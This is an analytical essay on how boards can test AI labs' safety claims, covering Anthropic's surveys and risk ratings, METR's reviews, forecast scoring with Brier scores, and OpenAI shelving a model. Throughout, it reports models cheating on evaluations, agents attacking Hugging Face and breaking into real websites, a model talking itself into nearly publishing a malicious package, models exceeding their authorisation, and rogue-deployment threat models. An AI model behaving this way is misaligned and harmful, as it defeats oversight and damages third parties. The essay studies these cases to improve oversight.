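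Five of the 16 first chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR then learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the model was unlikely to qualify and one person's answer was missing.

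The choice of answers matters more than the miscount. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 15 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result, and a board would have had good reason to worry. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-up could also have skewed the results, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied danger. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model qualifies, but one of them ticks "unlikely" by mistake, and two of the other 12 make the opposite mistake. Five people have then given alarming answers. Following up with those five corrects two mistakes but misses the person who wrongly ticked "unlikely", so the final count is three instead of four. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16. METR saw no sign that Anthropic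 had pressed the five people it contacted to change their minds, though METR had read only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample of 16 people was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all had said no, as many as 17% of its researchers could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

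Staff can also overestimate AI's abilities. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. People who overrate the help they get from AI could also overrate its ability to replace a colleague. A better survey would therefore ask for predictions the company can check later, such as how many of next month's tasks the model will finish without help.

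Anthropic conceded in February that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The August report still relies on opinion in places. Its estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% comes from one interview.

People can also disagree about what a failed test shows. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz discusses experiments that the model ran badly, in one case idling for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. He doesn't think this is good evidence that the model can't do research, because a sensible user would step in, fix the instructions and try again. Testers could settle the point by doing that and reporting both scores.

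In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one, since a high figure may impress investors but also suggests that a danger threshold is near. People could check the index by rating 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the models' answers. If the models rate 52 of those tasks as led by Claude and people rate 30 that way, the true share is probably closer to 15% than to 26%.

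### Whether an outsider repeated any of it

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the February model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own tests and on months of people using the model without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

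Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic published its finding, so a board that had to decide in February could not have used it. When METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the danger was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could dramatically speed up progress without full automation, for example if it ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction. METR couldn't check Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or hacking, because it lacked expertise in those fields.

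Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR released two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic had written it and one of the report as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. Readers can therefore see both the original miscount and the planned correction.

METR was more favorable about a separate document on Claude Opus 4.6, which covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April to request an external review, but did not request one of the August report.

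An outsider's test can leave as much uncertainty as the company's own. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR therefore couldn't confirm a single number, but a board could still learn that the model cheated often enough to change the result 24-fold.

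METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR thought the models plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

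In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the attack differed slightly from the event METR had described, but it is more consistent with METR's warning than with the belief that agents do only what their developers permit.

METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with developers affected these choices. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still calls this study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, a claim that someone outside METR should evaluate.

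### What the authors' past judgements proved worth

Anthropic has rated the danger of misalignment or sabotage several times in the past year:

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
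| August 2026 | All current models, including Model 2 | Low |

The wording barely changed while the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. Without a number for each, nobody can show that a past rating was wrong.

Some of these ratings also depend on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model shows no new worrying behaviour and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. METR argued similarly in November 2025, when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step up from models it had already assessed.

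This saves work, but small increases in risk compound. If each of six models is 20% riskier than the one before, the last is about three times as risky as the model the company examined from scratch. The practice also means one mistake can spread through a whole series of reports. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after the period the August report covered, so a reader of its system card should check which findings come from tests of that model and which rely on its predecessors. METR also lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5, done with Anthropic's cooperation, which a reader can compare with the card.

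Anthropic's models broke into real websites in three incidents during tests in 2026. According to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The next day Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, with a risk rating of "very low". Three weeks later it raised the overall rating to "low".

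A second error concerned biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on itself after it found the gap, and it deserves credit for publishing this. But in both cases it had overestimated how well its safeguards were working, and a board should be most sceptical when the same authors say they would notice if something went wrong.

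Anthropic has corrected smaller claims more quickly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, the company clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers can use a log of such corrections to see which kinds of claim its reports tend to overstate.

### How to score a forecaster

When assessors give probabilities, a board can score those forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the forecast.

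Suppose a safety team forecasts 20 events at 30% each, and two of them happen. Its score is

(2 × 0.7² + 18 × 0.3²)/20 = (0.98 + 1.62)/20 = 0.13

A team that forecast 10% for each would have scored

(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²)/20 = (1.62 + 0.18)/20 = 0.09

The team that said 30% was probably too alarmed, not just unlucky. If the events were independent and each had a 30% chance, two or fewer would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

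The score also rewards honesty. If assessors believe the chance is p but report q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Forecasters can't change the last term, so they do best by reporting the probability they believe (q = p). But someone who believes 10% and shades the forecast to 4% can expect to lose only 0.0036 points, much less than a promotion is worth.

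For rare catastrophes the score is nearly useless. If a disaster has a true chance of 1% a year, and one assessor says 1% while another says 0.1%, the one who understates the danger gets the better score in every quiet year. If the disaster strikes once in a century, their scores for the century are 0.0099 and 0.0100. The board would have to wait 100 years to see that tiny difference, and the disaster might destroy the company long before then.

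### Precursor events

A board can instead score forecasts of smaller events that would have to happen before a catastrophe. To do serious harm, a misaligned model would have to attempt something harmful, escape notice and then overcome whatever the company did to stop it. Attempts and missed detections happen often enough for the board to count them.

For example, a safety team could permit outsiders to let a test model reach the internet ten times without warning the team, and forecast a 95% chance of noticing each time within a week. If the team notices six of the ten, its Brier score is 0.36, while a forecast of 60% would have scored a better 0.24. If the team's estimate of catastrophic risk assumed that 5% of harmful acts would go unnoticed, and the true figure is 40%, that estimate should rise eightfold unless something else changes.

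The same method would have helped with Anthropic's missing filters. Each day, someone could send a dangerous request through every route to the model, including the ones contractors use, and record how many of the requests get an answer. A gap would then last a day instead of 11 months.

A single incident can also show how a larger failure might begin. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of a model, Mythos 5, that was about to publish a malicious software package during a test. The model "correctly identified" that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. Assessors could forecast how often the next model will make that mistake, then check the forecast by testing the model in both realistic and obviously artificial settings.

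A good record on precursors doesn't prove that a team is right about catastrophes. A model might hide serious misbehavior much more carefully than small rule violations, so the monitors would look better than they are. The last step, stopping an attack the company has noticed, is also hard to rehearse at full scale. But if a team can't predict how often its monitors fail, there is little reason to trust its estimates for catastrophes, which are rarer.

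### What a costly decision shows

A company can also try to earn trust by giving up revenue. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the newer model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

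The "Critical" label was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI, which began to release Astra two days later while restricting its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A warning that a model is dangerously good at something can also make customers want it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, though OpenAI still had Astra to sell.

The shelving shows that an unwelcome test result reached people who could stop a release, and they acted on it. NASA's managers did less with the evidence on the O-rings. The shelving is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure does not always outweigh such results at OpenAI.

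A team's decision to block a model is only weak evidence that the team judges risk accurately. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous. A careful team blocks eight of those and 5% of the safe ones, about 12 or 13 models in all. An overcautious team also blocks eight of the dangerous models, but it blocks 40% of the safe ones, for a total of 44. Someone who knows only that a team blocked a model should think the team is more likely to be the overcautious one, because it blocks about three and a half times as many models.

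OpenAI made both decisions within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, when another visible failure would have brought heavy blame. The same test result might not have stopped a release in June.

Outsiders also don't see the objections that failed. If safety staff opposed ten releases and won once, the public hears only about that one release. OpenAI's board could ask for a list of every objection staff raised in the past two years, with the evidence for each and how executives responded.

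OpenAI could also have someone outside the company take the tests that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and run them on the version of Astra that customers already use. If the older model rarely exceeds its authority, the assessors found a real difference and OpenAI acted on it. If the older model exceeds its authority nearly as often as GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI is selling a model that fails the standard it applied to the new one.
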